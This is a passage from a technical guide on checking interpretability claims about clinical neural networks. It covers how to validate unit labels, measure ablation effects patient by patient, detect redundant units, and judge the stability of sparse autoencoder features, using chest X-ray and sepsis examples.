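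Of the 20 images that activate the unit most strongly, 18 show consolidation, but only 102 of the other 380 images on which it fires do (27%). The remaining 278 might show tumours, fluid from heart failure, or just the typical look of X-rays taken on a portable machine. A reviewer who saw only the top 20 would naturally conclude that the unit is right nine times out of ten. The reviewer also couldn't estimate recall from the top 20, because they exclude the 380 X-rays that show consolidation but don't make the unit fire.

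The label has some basis, since consolidation appears in 5% of all the X-rays and in 30% of those that activate the unit. It would be fair to describe the unit as "more often active when consolidation is present", but not as "detects consolidation". The reviewer could have learned this from the same number of images, chosen differently. About six of 20 randomly chosen X-rays that activate the unit would show consolidation, and about five of 20 randomly chosen X-rays with consolidation would activate the unit.

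All these figures depend on the cut-off for counting a unit as firing. A higher cut-off would probably raise precision and lower recall, so the manufacturer should state the cut-off and fix it before the test. Oikarinen and colleagues and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so they use "precision" to mean recall as defined here, and vice versa. A file that gives either number should state what it is a share of.

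### How top examples mislead

Real units behave like the invented one. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes an automatic labelling method for image networks. Its labels fit well for the 0.1% of images that activated a unit most, but images from the top 1% and top 5% often showed concepts only slightly related to the label. Colour labels fit these images better than labels for more complex concepts did. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) warns that the top nine images for a polysemantic unit may reflect just one of the things it responds to. An auditor who suspects a shortcut can learn more from images with middling activations. In an example from *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), such images revealed a bias that the model was known to have, while the most strongly activating images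 did not.

The choice of probing set can completely change the name given to a unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used four collections of text to study a language model with no clinical purpose. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that most activated it were about historical events and began with dates. Sentences from novels suggested a third reading. Across the four collections, the annotated neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. A label based on one hospital's X-rays may therefore not hold for another's.

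Bolukbasi and colleagues also included a control that the mammogram studies lacked. Their annotators did not know whether a set of ten sentences came from the top of a list or from a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons, 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of the random draws. In this model, top sentences usually share a pattern, but they do so about as often for an arbitrary mixture of neurons as for a single neuron. The researchers attribute this partly to the model placing similar sentences close together, so that the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of related sentences.

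Bau and colleagues got a different result for an image network. When they replaced the units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random combinations of them, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Both the networks and the tests differ, since IoU is computed over the whole labelled set rather than ten sentences. An auditor can still compare a clinical model's units with random directions. If the random directions yield top images as coherent as those of unit 212, the coherence is no evidence that unit 212 is special.

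A unit can also be misnamed when two things often appear together. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) describe a feature that responded to spider webs but that standard methods labelled "spider", because almost all its top images contained a spider. To separate the two, they look for images that closely resemble the top ones but activate the feature less than average, which in this case showed spiders and insects without webs. The same approach would also work for unit 212, with tumours and collapsed lungs as the look-alikes.

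The new method was also tested on 64 sparse autoencoder features from a model for diagnosing skin lesions. Several methods labelled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", which describes a way of taking the picture. Look-alike images taken in the same way did not activate the feature, so this could not be the whole explanation, and the new method chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. Even the best combination of method and candidate labels reached an average correlation of only about 0.25 between a feature's activation and the presence of what its label named, as judged by another model rather than a dermatologist. At full strength, the new method did worse than some older ones, apparently because the look-alikes were so similar to the top-activating images that subtracting them also removed useful information.

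Instead of searching for an image that strongly activates a unit, analysts sometimes create one by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the unit's activation is as high as possible. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compared such images with photographs in an ordinary image classifier. Through the first two-thirds of the network, activations for a synthetic image of a class differed from those for real photographs of that class about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated classes differ from each other. The paper also proved that, without strong prior knowledge of how a unit behaves, nobody can reliably predict its activation on other inputs from its extremes. Someone with access to a model can also change what the synthetic images show while barely affecting how the model handles real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend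 using synthetic images to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim about it.

### Which scores expose a wrong label

A score for a unit's name should fall when the name gets worse, but many common scores do not. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by starting with a name that fits a unit and damaging its labels in two ways. In the missing-labels test, they deleted half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they marked random inputs as positive until the number of positives had doubled, which imitates a name that is too broad. A score passes if it drops noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests.

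The same damage, applied to the figures for unit 212, shows how a measure can fail. The table gives the values expected on average. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum.

| Measure | Original labels | Half deleted | Doubled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30% | 15% | 34% |
| Recall | 24% | 24% | 13% |
| Accuracy | 93.4% | 94.7% | 88.7% |
| Overlap (IoU) | 15% | 10% | 11% |
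| F1 | 27% | 18% | 19% |

Precision goes up slightly when the label becomes too broad, because a few of the added images activate the unit. Recall does not change when the label becomes too narrow. Accuracy, the share of images on which label and unit agree, improves when half of the labels disappear. Most X-rays neither show consolidation nor activate the unit, and these agreements make up most of the accuracy score. A unit that never fired would agree with the label on 95% of the images, more than unit 212 does. Only the overlap and F1 fall in both columns.

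Five measures passed both tests in the study: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC failed one of the two tests, and which one depended on whether the researchers used the label to predict the activation or the reverse. Measures failed mainly because a large error hardly changes many of the scores when a concept appears in few inputs, as most clinical findings do. On units whose correct label was known, correlation over all inputs best separated right labels from wrong ones. The tests used image and language models outside medicine, and Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing them as a minimum requirement.

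The tests also show the problem with asking an expert whether a label fits a unit's top images. This measures only a kind of precision, and broad labels score well on it. For unit 212, "chest X-ray" fits all of the top 20 images, while "consolidation" fits 18.

Adding a few random inputs to the top ones does not solve the problem. This mixture also failed the extra-labels test, even with correlation as the measure. For unit 212, 20 random X-rays would contain on average only 1.3 disagreements between unit and label. A reviewer would see these and the two among the top 20, about three errors in 40 images, and think the label was good.

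The language-model study had a similar problem with the ratings GPT-4 gave its own explanations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that each rating came from ten text samples, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong half the time, but it will usually get a perfect rating because "2001" is unlikely to appear in five random samples. The researchers instead wrote sentences containing things each explanation covered, and separately collected text on which the neuron fired. For 300 neurons with ratings of at least 0.8, the average F1 was 0.56. Explanations assigned to random neurons scored zero, so the real ones were informative. But among these 300, higher ratings did not go with higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

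### Chance and the size of the test

A search through many units and labels will find some matches that look good only by chance. With 2,048 units and 14 labels, there are 28,672 pairs. If one wrong pair in a thousand looks convincing by chance, the search will produce nearly 30 false detectors. The manufacturer should therefore choose each unit's label on one set of images and test it on another.

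Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how large an error such a search allows. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured value for every one of C candidate labels lies within r of its true value, where

r = √( ln(2C/δ) / 2m )

For accuracy, m is the number of images in the probing set; for precision, the number on which the unit fires; and for recall, the number that show the finding. Unit 212 fired on 400 images, and its label has a precision of 30%. If the manufacturer chose that one label in advance, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. If it picked the best of 1,000 labels on the same images, the margin is nearly 12 points. The formula assumes that the images are a random sample, so it gives no margin for a unit's top 20 images.

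Yan and colleagues also propose checking whether the name is stable. They draw a new probing set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, then run the labelling method again and record the chosen name. After 100 rounds, they report the smallest group of names that accounts for at least 95 of the choices. If "consolidation" is chosen in 60 rounds, "pleural effusion" in 25 and "portable X-ray" in 15, the manufacturer should report all three names, not just "consolidation". A reviewer can easily ask for this check, but it reuses the same images, so it would miss a change like that of neuron 221, which appeared only in new material. It also can't find the right name if that name is missing from the list.

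A more direct test changes the input. *DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018), a system for matching units with hypotheses about them, replaces one word in a sentence. For a unit that supposedly detects conjunctions, it might replace "and" with "or", another conjunction, and separately with "chicken", a noun. If the label is right, the activation should change more with "chicken". The same test could work for a model that reads clinical notes. If a unit supposedly detects blood thinners, replacing "warfarin" with "apixaban", another blood thinner, should barely change its activation, while replacing it with "paracetamol" should lower it. Changing a single finding in an X-ray without altering the rest of the image is harder, so reviewers will mostly have to rely on well-matched pairs of real images.

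Recent medical work involves far larger searches. *CXR-LanIC* (2025) describes a chest X-ray system that starts with 1.5 million candidate patterns and keeps about 500 to 1,000. Each pattern it keeps must be selective, be relevant to one of five diagnoses, and have a name that reaches at least 80% agreement when a language model checks it on held-out examples. Testing on held-out examples helps guard against chance matches. But the 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those examples failed to activate the pattern, as was the case with 18 out of 20 for unit 212. *MedSAE* (2025), another chest X-ray study, reports that naming such features remains a major challenge across medical work.

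### Errors in the reference labels

All of these scores depend on correct labels for consolidation, and the labels in public chest X-ray collections are doubtful. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two board-certified radiologists each read 120 images from each of two standard collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in both collections. Agreement was weak for pneumonia in particular, which the study links to the difficulty of seeing subtle opacities.

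Such errors can lower or raise a unit's score. Random mistakes make a good unit look worse than it is, and they might explain part of unit 212's low precision. If the network learned from labels with the same systematic mistakes, a unit can reproduce them and score higher as a result. A manufacturer can avoid both problems by having radiologists relabel the test images without seeing the activations, and by including a random sample of images that did not activate the unit.

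## Measuring what a unit does, patient by patient

Once the label of unit 212 has passed its tests, the effect claim still needs its own. An analyst runs the model on a patient, replaces the unit's activation with another value, and runs the model again. Researchers call this ablation. If f(x) is the model's output for patient x, and f(x; aₖ = r) is the output when unit k has the value r instead, the effect of unit k on that patient is

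Eₖ(x) = f(x) − f(x; aₖ = r)

A positive effect means that the unit raised the score. All the later layers recompute with the new value, so the effect includes the unit's indirect influence on the score. The same calculation works for a direction or for a feature extracted by a sparse autoencoder.

A clinical network normally gives the same output each time it processes the same data, so setting a unit to a given replacement value changes one patient's output by an exact amount. Only averages over patients need a confidence interval.

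### One unit with opposite effects

Lactate in the blood often rises in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It also rises for a while after a seizure, even if the patient has no infection. Suppose a small network estimates the risk of sepsis from two hidden units. Unit u is 1 if the patient has raised lactate, and unit v is 1 if the patient has had a recent seizure. Otherwise, they are 0. The network combines them as follows:

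logit = −2 + 3 ReLU(u − v) − ReLU(u + v − 1)

The network converts the logit, a score, into a risk using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). The term ReLU(u − v) is 1 only for patients with raised lactate and no seizure, and ReLU(u + v − 1) is 1 only for patients with both raised lactate and a seizure. The table shows what happens when an analyst sets u to zero.

| Patient | Logit | Risk | Logit without u | Risk without u | Effect of u |
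|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised lactate, no seizure | 1 | 73% | −2 | 12% | +3 |
| Raised lactate, recent seizure | −3 | 5% | −2 | 12% | −1 |
| Normal lactate | −2 | 12% | −2 | 12% | 0 |

The label "raised lactate" fits unit u with 100% precision and recall. But the unit raises the predicted risk of sepsis only in patients without a seizure. The model can reasonably give lactate less weight after a seizure, but a clinician might question why it gives seizure patients with raised lactate a lower risk than those with normal lactate. Neither the label nor an average effect would show this reversal.

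If a quarter of the raised-lactate patients at one hospital have had a seizure, the unit's average effect across the whole group is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = +2. At a hospital with a large epilepsy unit, where three quarters have had one, the average is 0. The network's weights are the same at both hospitals, and only the mix of patients differs. An auditor at the second hospital who looked only at the average would conclude that the unit does nothing, although it changes the score of every patient with raised lactate.

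A confidence interval does not reveal the problem. With 400 raised-lactate patients at the first hospital, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 1.8 to 2.2, but none of those patients has an effect in that range. The average also depends on which patients are included. If only a tenth of the first hospital's patients have raised lactate, the average over all patients is +0.2.

The size of an effect also depends on whether it is measured on the logit scale or the risk scale. In the table, an effect of +3 on the logit raises the risk from 12% to 73%. If other findings had already brought the logit to 1, the same +3 would raise the risk from 73% to 98%, and might not change what the clinician does. An audit should therefore report effects on both scales and how many patients cross the alert threshold.

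### What to put in the unit's place

Zero is a natural replacement for a ReLU unit's activation, because an inactive ReLU unit outputs zero. Analysts also use the unit's average activation over a set of patients, or its activation for another patient chosen at random. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes using a constant tuned to keep the model's loss low.

These choices give different answers. Suppose a fifth of the patients have raised lactate, so the average of u is 0.2. For a patient with raised lactate and no seizure, replacing u with the average gives an effect of +2.4 instead of +3. For a patient with normal lactate and no seizure, it gives −0.6 instead of 0. Both answers are correct. Replacing u with zero compares the patient with someone who has normal lactate, while replacing it with the average compares the patient with the hospital's typical level. The second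 comparison can therefore change from one hospital to another, even for the same patient.

If the analyst uses another patient's value, the replacement is 0 in four draws out of five, which gives an effect of +3, and 1 in the fifth, which gives no effect, so a single draw can mislead. When McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model in *The Hydra Effect*, they took replacement values from 15 other inputs and still found that the results varied substantially from one replacement to another.

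A replacement can also put the network into a state that never occurs in practice. Unit u is always 0 or 1, so the later units never normally receive 0.2 from it. Zero can cause a similar problem. If every patient with a seizure in the training data also had raised lactate, setting u to zero for such a patient creates a combination that never occurred in training. The output then shows how the network extrapolates, which may have little to do with its behavior on real patients. Using another patient's value keeps the unit within its normal range, but that value can still conflict with the rest of the original patient's data.

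No replacement value is always the least disruptive. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed growing numbers of channels from image classifiers and found that replacing their activations with averages did significantly more damage than replacing them with zeros. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found the opposite in language models, where zeros were so disruptive that the researchers had to keep more components to maintain performance. A manufacturer should therefore report results for at least two replacements. If the sign of the effect depends on the replacement, the claim that the unit "drives" the score needs to name the one used.

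The same replacement can disturb some patients' data more than others. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts ablations on a dose scale, using pairs of true and false statements given to language models. A dose of +1 leaves a neuron at its original value, 0 puts it midway between its values for the two statements, and −1 gives it its value for the opposite statement. Setting the neuron to zero or to its average gives a different dose for each statement. For the chest X-ray model, the equivalent would be to move unit 212 in steps between its values for a consolidated lung and a similar clear one, and plot the score at each step.

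Swapping values between inputs can also test the label and the effect together. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* describes a language model completing "The year after 2023 is" with one neuron set to the value it took for a different input. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match the other input. Similarly, giving unit 212 its value from a consolidated X-ray while the model reads a clear one should raise the pneumonia score, and the reverse swap should lower it. This is a stricter test than looking for damage, because the label implies which way the score should move.

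### Damage from any disturbance

A score may fall after an ablation because that part of the network is sensitive to any change. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on five image classifiers with 50,000 photographs. They removed blocks, which are much larger than single units, by replacing each block's output with its average. They then repeated each test with a scrambled version of the change, which was equally large and in the same place but no longer matched to what the block had computed.

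In the smallest of the three MambaVision models, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the scrambled change lowered it by nearly the same amount. In DeiT-Small, a model with a different design, the real and scrambled changes differed by up to 8.7 points in a single layer, so the control can detect a difference. In some layers, though, the scrambled change did more harm. The result also depended on the number of scrambled versions. In one block of a third model, Swin-T, the apparent difference was 1.65 points with one version and 0.32 with the average of ten.

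The matching control for unit 212 is to shift other, randomly chosen units in the same layer, each by the same amount. If shifting them lowers the pneumonia score just as much, the drop from shifting unit 212 is no evidence that the unit carries information about consolidation that other units don't.

The result can also depend on which output the analyst measures. In the smallest MambaVision model, Kousar and Zia found almost no relation between a block's specific effects on accuracy and on the probability of the correct answer (rank correlation 0.06). A clinical unit might shift many risk scores without changing any alerts, or change a few alerts while barely moving the average score.

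### What overall accuracy leaves out

Much of the evidence on single units comes from ordinary image classifiers, so it shows what can happen in a clinical network but not how often. Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more to the network. They scored each unit by taking the difference between its mean activation for the class that activated it most and its mean activation for all other classes, then dividing by the sum of the two means. A unit active for only one class scores 1. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured the change in test loss.

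A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In networks that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units might mislead people about how a network works. But they measured selectivity for whole classes, not for concepts such as consolidation, and they measured damage over the whole test set.

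Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring how much accuracy each class lost when a unit was removed. One unit in a network that recognised 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Without it, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and for bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points. A unit's selectivity predicted the loss in the worst-affected class much better than it predicted the loss in overall accuracy.

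The largest of 365 drops will be partly due to chance. But each class had 200 test images, so a fall of 23 percentage points means about 46 more errors in one class, which is too many to attribute to chance alone. The two studies are compatible because a unit can be vital to a few classes and irrelevant to the rest.

A later paper, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), adds that in some earlier experiments the class on which performance fell was not always the one the unit was selective for, and that gains in other classes could hide the loss. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a unit's label to decide which patients to check. Suppose that children make up 2% of the pneumonia cases in a test set, and removing unit 212 lowers sensitivity among them by 20 points. If nothing changes for adults, overall sensitivity falls by 0.4 points. If the file reported only that overall figure, removing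 the unit would look harmless.

A unit's effects are also spread across inputs that activate it strongly and weakly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero and measured the impact on every test image, combining the changes in accuracy and loss. They added up the sizes of these impacts, regardless of whether the channel had helped or harmed. The 0.2% of images that activated a channel most accounted for 1.5% of its total impact on average. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Channels had more impact on the images that activated them strongly, especially in later layers, but there were too few of these images to account for much of the total.

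In the earlier example, the manufacturer chose a name for unit 212 by looking at its top 20 images out of 10,000, which is also 0.2%. If the unit behaved like an average ResNet-50 channel, the reviewer could learn almost nothing from those images about where its effect lies. An effect that a manufacturer measures only on the top images may not extend to the ordinary patients who make up most of a clinic's list.

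### When other units carry the same information

An ablation can also miss an effect because another unit compensates for the one removed. Suppose that units A and B both respond to consolidation, and either is enough to raise the logit by 3. Removing just one changes nothing because the other is still active, but removing both lowers the logit by 3. A manufacturer who tested one unit at a time would report that neither unit affects the logit.

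Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found this kind of overlap in a small network that read handwritten digits. Its first hidden layer had only 20 units, and some were essential. Without unit 12, overall accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points. Removing others had little effect alone but more in pairs. When the researchers removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misread more than half of the sixes that it still read correctly after losing either one alone. Some removals improved accuracy on particular digits. Without unit 3, accuracy on fives rose by 5.7 points, although overall accuracy fell by 25.4.

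Larger networks can compensate in a more complicated way. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with seven billion parameters on 1,209 prompts about facts. They removed whole attention layers, which move information between tokens, and compared the total and direct effects of each removal. The total effect includes every later layer's response to the removal, as in the formula above. To measure the direct effect, they held the other components at their original values, which isolates what the removed layer itself adds to the output.

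The total effect of removing a layer was often smaller than the direct effect, which suggests that other parts of the network compensated for the removal. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some later layers contributed more after the removal, and others stopped lowering the score. The researchers call this self-repair. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

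*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an older language model. The model has to finish a sentence in which John gives a drink to somebody, and the only other person mentioned is Mary. Three attention heads (parts of attention layers) help the model choose "Mary", whose score is normally 2.57 higher than that of "John". Removing all three heads shrinks this lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

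Gong and colleagues also proved that testing one component at a time can miss backups. A completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and lack of effect as a component that does nothing, so no score calculated from those measurements can tell them apart. They therefore remove the main components first, then remove each remaining one in turn and check whether its effect has grown. This separated the eight backup heads from the others with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network.

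Researchers disagree about why compensation happens. Gong and colleagues describe backups that become active when the main components are removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the removed one in the intact model, and that ablation ends this opposition. In four language models, they fitted a straight line for each later component, relating its contribution to how much of the original signal remained. The lines predicted contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden switch. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both patterns in another language model, where backup activity grew and suppression faded as the researchers removed ten heads one by one. Under either explanation, the fall in the score understates the removed component's contribution.

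Kousar and Zia found that separate tests can miss even more of the effect of a larger group. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing all six attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Scrambled changes of the same size, aligned across the blocks in the same way, lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 times the sum of their separate losses. Only nine of the model's 66 possible pairs of blocks had a significant joint effect beyond the sum of their separate effects, so testing pairs can also miss most of a larger group's effect.

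### Units and directions

Looking for a direction rather than a single unit can help when many units carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) examined a small language model whose units combine information by explicit logical rules. One unit distinguished common function words, such as "the", from words that carry content. Removing it changed the loss by less than 0.001. Oskin then removed the direction that separated the two kinds of word, which took the information away from every unit that carried it. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. For a direction that marked sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

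The unit's activity was therefore good evidence that the network was using the distinction, even though the unit was dispensable. The model had an unusual design, and a ratio can look impressive when a random direction has almost no effect, so an auditor should ask for the absolute effects too. Still, the result shows how a manufacturer can be right that a network uses a distinction but wrong that it depends on a particular unit. If removing unit 212 changes nothing but removing a consolidation direction lowers the pneumonia score, the claim in the file should be about the direction.

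Not every unit is dispensable. Ahmad and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on judging whether statements were true or false. When they replaced one neuron's value with the value it took on the opposite statement, the model's preference for the correct answer fell by 52.7%. An auditor therefore has to test whether a unit is redundant instead of assuming that it is or isn't.

Heavy reliance on single units may also be a warning sign. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the same photographs. The five that did best on new images lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. Networks that had memorised random labels were especially sensitive to removal. Because this work used simple datasets, it gives a reviewer a reason to look harder at performance on patients from new sites, but it doesn't set a threshold for approving clinical models.

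### Sharing the credit between units

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, tries to divide the effect of a group fairly among its members. The analyst starts with all n units replaced, restores them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output when its turn comes. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order:

φₖ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S ∪ {k}) − f(S)]

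Here S runs over every set of units that leaves out unit k, and f(S) is the output when only the units in S have their original values. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) uses this approach to assign a network's neurons responsibility for changes in its predictions. The values always add up to the total effect of restoring all the units, whereas the effects of ablating units one at a time may not.

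Calculating Shapley values exactly is impossible for a real layer, because 2,048 units form 2²⁰⁴⁸ sets. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimates the values from samples and focuses the sampling on finding the most important units. In Inception-v3, an image classifier, removing just the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroyed its accuracy. So the method can find units that matter together, including some that single ablations might miss.

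However, a Shapley value does not show how the units' effects combine. The table compares three networks in which A and B are both active and together add 3 to the logit.

| How the network uses A and B | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
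| Both are necessary | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

If either unit alone is enough to produce the full effect of 3, the first unit the analyst restores contributes 3 and the other contributes nothing, so each unit's average over the two orders is 1.5. If both units are necessary, the second one restored contributes all 3, and the average is again 1.5. The Shapley values are identical, but a fault in unit A would have no consequence in the first network and would remove the whole effect in the second.

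The sign of a Shapley value can also mislead. For the sepsis patient with raised lactate and a recent seizure, with zero as the replacement, u adds 3 to the logit if it is restored before v and subtracts 1 if it is restored after. Its Shapley value is the average, +1. A manufacturer relying on that value would report that raised lactate increased this patient's risk, although the risk would rise from 5% to 12% without u. This happens because half of the calculation describes a patient who has not had a seizure. A manufacturer that reports Shapley values for units should put the single and joint effects beside them.

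### A procedure for reporting effects

Before testing unit 212, the manufacturer should agree with the reviewer on the output, the replacements and the patients. The patients should include people with and without consolidation, with strong, weak and zero activations, and from every site in the validation data. For each patient, the file should record the original score, the score after each replacement, and the size of the change to the unit. Running the model a second time takes little compute, so there is rarely a good reason to test only a handful of images.

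The manufacturer should then report the distribution of effects, not just the average. It should give the median, the spread, the shares of patients whose scores the unit raises and lowers, and the number who cross the alert threshold. It should repeat these figures for each site and each subgroup used in the clinical results, with the number of patients in each.

These subgroups may not include the one that matters. Perhaps nobody at the first hospital would think to tabulate seizures, but a plot of the effects would show one cluster at +3 and another at −1. The reviewer can compare the patients in the two clusters, suggest a reason for the difference, and check it on new patients.

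To look for redundancy, the manufacturer can start with units whose activations rise and fall with those of unit 212, since a layer of 2,048 units has more than two million pairs, too many to test. It should then follow the approach of Gong and colleagues, removing unit 212 and measuring again how much each other unit matters. That takes about 4,100 runs per patient. If several units gain importance, the manufacturer should remove them as a group. It should also test the direction that best separates consolidated from clear images, choosing the direction on one set of patients and measuring its effect on another.

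Every result needs a comparison with the effect of shifting random units or directions in the same layer by the same amount. At least ten such comparisons are advisable, and a group of units needs to be compared with random groups of the same size. The comparisons should cover each patient subgroup, since an effect that stands out among adults may be no larger than chance among children. If unit 212 raises the score for most patients with consolidation but lowers it for those with a pacemaker, the manufacturer should say so in the claim itself and give the figures for both groups.

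## Features learned by sparse autoencoders and whether they are stable enough to cite

If unit 212 responds to consolidation, pacemakers and tumours, no short label will fit it. The usual explanation for such units is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that each concept has its own direction in the network's activations. If so, recovering those directions would let someone read concepts that no single unit isolates. Researchers usually do this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and they call the directions they find features. *MedSAE* reports some support for this idea in chest X-rays, where features were easier to interpret and more specific to one concept than the raw activations they came from.

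A manufacturer might write "feature 1840 represents consolidation" instead of citing a hidden unit. This claim needs the same tests as a claim about a unit, to check that the label fits and that the feature affects the model's output. It also needs a test of stability, because the feature comes from a second network, the sparse autoencoder, which might have learned different features if it had been trained again.

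### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let h be the list of activations in one layer for one patient, or for one token of the patient's record. An encoder turns h into a longer list z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Each number in z is the activation of one feature, and σ keeps it at zero or above. Each column of D is a feature's direction, the pattern that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts the weights E and D and the constants b and c to minimise

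L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity that keeps most features at zero for any given input. Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Neither version of the loss refers to medicine. Researchers hope that the sparsest accurate description of h will use the network's own concepts.

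In the earlier toy example, consolidation activated unit A, a rib fracture activated unit B, and a pacemaker activated both. Suppose an SAE has a feature for each finding, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A pacemaker gives the activations (1, 1), which the SAE can reconstruct from the consolidation and fracture features at strength 1 each, for a total activity of 2, or from the pacemaker feature alone at strength 1.41. The penalty is lower for the pacemaker feature, so the SAE uses it and isolates a finding that neither unit did. But a patient with both consolidation and a fracture also produces (1, 1), and the pacemaker feature will activate for that patient too, because an SAE cannot recover a distinction that is missing from the layer's activations.

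The people who train an SAE choose the size of its dictionary, m, which is usually several times the number of units. A larger dictionary tends to divide concepts more finely. *Glyph* (2026), which describes a system for clinical data, warns that standard TopK SAEs tend to produce only fine-grained features and neglect broader concepts. A consolidation feature might then split into one for each lobe of the lung, and removing any one of them would affect few patients. A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain a feature that matches a concept by chance. For this reason, *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) sorts every model's features into the same number of groups before comparing the models.

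The number of active features, K, largely determines how much of h the SAE can reproduce. Researchers measure this as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always using the average. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) varied K and the dictionary size on a health-record model. Raising K from 8 to 16 to 32 increased explained variance from 0.67 to 0.85 to 0.94. With K at 16, quadrupling the dictionary from 1,536 to 6,144 features increased explained variance by only 0.01.

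### Three thousand features from health records

That study, which appeared in May 2026, examined FlatASCEND, a model with 14.5 million parameters that processes a patient's record as a sequence of codes and predicts the next one. A code might stand for a troponin result in the highest fifth of values or a prescription for metformin. At each code, a layer holds 384 numbers, which the SAE represents with 3,072 features, 16 of them active at a time. Sainsbury and colleagues trained separate SAEs at ten points in the network, on outpatient records from the INSPECT dataset and on intensive care records from MIMIC-IV.

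The share of INSPECT features that responded to just one code fell from 45.7% at the input layer to 0.5% at layer 6, where the average feature responded to about 30 codes. A label for a feature at that depth therefore has to summarise a mixture. For example, feature 2187, from layer 6 of the MIMIC-IV model, responded most often to a high level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, but also to high white cell counts and electrolyte replacement. When the researchers related each feature separately to survival, this one was the strongest predictor of death.

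High troponin results accounted for only 30% of this feature's activations, so labelling it "raised troponin" in a regulatory file would be misleading. The survival analysis tested one feature at a time, so it does not show that the feature predicts death any better than the troponin result itself. It also does not show that the feature affects the model's output.

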